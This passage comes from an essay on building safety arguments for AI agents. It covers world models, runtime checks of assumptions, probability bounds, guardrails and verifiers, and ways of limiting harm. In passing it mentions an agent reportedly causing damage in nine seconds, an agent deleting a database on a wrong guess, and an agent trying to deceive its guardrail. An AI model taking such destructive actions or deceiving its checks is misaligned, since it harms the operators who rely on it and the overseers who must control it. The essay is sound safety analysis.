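A model that is accurate now can become wrong once the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who drive more aggressively around self-driving cars after getting used to them. A company can look for such changes by introducing a system in stages. If the agent's restarts work less well as it handles a larger share of the faults, the mechanism has changed, perhaps because spare capacity is running out. A successful small trial supports the premise only for systems of about that size.

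The other safeguard is to keep checking assumptions during use. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) treats every safety conclusion as conditional on assumptions about, for example, the sensors and operating conditions. When current evidence no longer supports an assumption, the system should revise its model, gather more information, hand over the decision or decline to act. A separate safety filter decides whether each action goes ahead. Checking during use works best when conditions worsen gradually, as when fog thickens. It's less useful when the first sign of trouble is the harm itself, and the PocketOS agent reportedly did its harm in only nine seconds. Stopping can also be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so the car needs a simpler backup that can bring it to a safe stop.

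How accurate the numbers must be depends on how long the system acts without a new check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a proof that a plan is safe for n steps, given a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the upper bound on the chance of an error at each step, is one in a thousand, a 10-step plan has at least a 99% chance of being safe, but for a 1,000-step plan the guarantee falls to 37%. A 99% guarantee for the longer plan would require an ε of about one in 100,000. Trials and good records can support a claim about ε for common situations, and observed error rates well above ε would refute it. For rare situations there may be no data, and the analyst should use a range instead of a single value.

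Simplifying a causal model can cause harm even when every arrow is right. Suppose the variable "restart" covers both an orderly restart, which never damages a disk, and cutting the power, which ruins a failing disk one time in ten. Human operators cut the power in 5% of restarts, so in their records a restart ruins 0.5% of failing disks. An agent that cuts the power half the time will ruin 5%. The records are accurate and restarts do affect disks as the graph shows, but the variable combines two actions that the agent uses in different proportions than the operators did.

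Dalrymple and colleagues hold their most rigorous world models to mathematicians' strict standard for a safe simplification. Anything the real system could do next must correspond to something the simplified model allows. In this example, a model would pass if it allowed for up to a 10% chance that any restart ruins a failing disk. The same method works for people, so an analyst who can't predict whether an engineer will notice a warning can require the system to be safe in both cases. But an analyst can't prove anything useful with a model that allows for too much, since almost any action is dangerous if everyone else does the worst thing possible.

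One possible harmful event that the simplified model rules out would refute this premise. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Even correct proofs could fail to prevent such attacks, because they covered the software and assumed how the hardware would behave.

### Can anyone model an open world?

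The obvious objection to all these proposals is that nobody could write an adequate causal model of everything a general-purpose agent deals with. That includes people, markets and other software, all of which react to what the agent does.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This is right, but for an open world the guarantee may weaken until it is worthless. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an agent might have such a model in a form that nobody can read. An agent can also do great damage without an accurate model, for example by deleting a database because it guessed wrongly. And a safety argument requires a broader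 understanding than an attack does, because it has to cover every route to harm rather than just one.

The best defense of using a world model is that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. An evaluator who relies on 3,000 clean tests also assumes that nothing important will differ in use. But this defense only shows that the alternatives have the same problem. Perhaps no method can justify deploying a very general agent, and a developer who can't make the case may have to restrict the agent or not release it.

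Restricting what a system is used for makes the causal model much smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with devices such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, or machines that provably block anyone without the right credentials from logging in. Burton likewise expects that developers will often have to narrow the conditions in which a system operates before they can complete the argument. But the system must actually be restricted. A company that models only restarts because its agent is only supposed to restart servers also assumes that there is no arrow from the agent to anything else. Narrow uses also give up much of what makes general agents attractive to buyers.

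Another option is to argue that the harm an agent can do is limited. Suppose the company copies its data every hour to a store that the agent can't reach. Even if the agent deletes everything it can, the company loses at most an hour of data. The company needs to know that the store is out of reach and that the copies work, which engineers can test, but it doesn't need to predict the agent's choices or estimate how often its commands go wrong. This seems the most promising approach for harms that people can limit in advance, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody can undo, such as leaking a secret.

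A company could also check each plan before the agent carries it out, instead of approving the agent for everything it might do. The model then has to cover only the present situation and a few steps ahead, and the bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ is much more favourable over so few steps. Dalrymple and colleagues would require the verifier to approve every output before it takes effect, and Bengio and colleagues would use the Scientist AI in a similar way.

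Even a guardrail that misses few harmful plans can allow regular accidents if agents carry out enough plans. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is harmful and the guardrail misses 1% of the harmful ones. One plan in a million then does harm, and a company whose agents carry out 10,000 plans a day can expect an accident about every 100 days. The actual miss rate may be higher than 1%. If the guardrail and the agent come from the same language model, they may share mistaken beliefs about what a command does and so fail on the same plans. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail at least as capable as the agent it checks, which would help against an agent that tries to deceive it but wouldn't remove mistaken beliefs that both got from the same training data. A plan can also be harmless by itself but dangerous in combination with other plans that passed the same check.

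### A wrong model or an unmodelled record

Every model of a complicated system will be wrong somewhere, so a developer might reasonably ask whether it is safer to rely on a plain record of past behaviour.

A good record deserves more trust than a doubtful causal model when the future will resemble the past, with the same policy, the same kinds of cases and the same surroundings. In the company where restarts work, for example, the log's 78% was correct, and an analyst who held free memory fixed because of a wrong causal graph would have made the prediction worse.

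A safety argument for a new agent is rarely in that position. If the analyst at the first company draws a graph without severity, the graph gives the same 78% as the log, and both are wrong. But by drawing the graph, the analyst claims that nothing unrecorded influences both restarts and recoveries. An operator who reads that claim can object that they don't restart badly broken servers, whereas the log contains no such claim to reject. So a wrong explicit model is usually better than an unmodelled record, as long as people who know the system can examine the model and the developer will change it when they object.

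Dalrymple and colleagues support their case for theory with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is suggestive, but it is itself an observed regularity with confounders, such as steel and inspections, which presumably improved over the same period.

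An explicit model does the most damage when its precision persuades people to drop other precautions. Suppose that a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a billion if the world model is right. The developer is 99% sure that it is, and thinks that the chance would be one in a thousand if it were wrong. The overall chance is then at most about

0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

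or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A stricter proof would barely reduce it, but the developer could reduce it by testing the model's assumptions or by keeping safeguards that don't depend on them.
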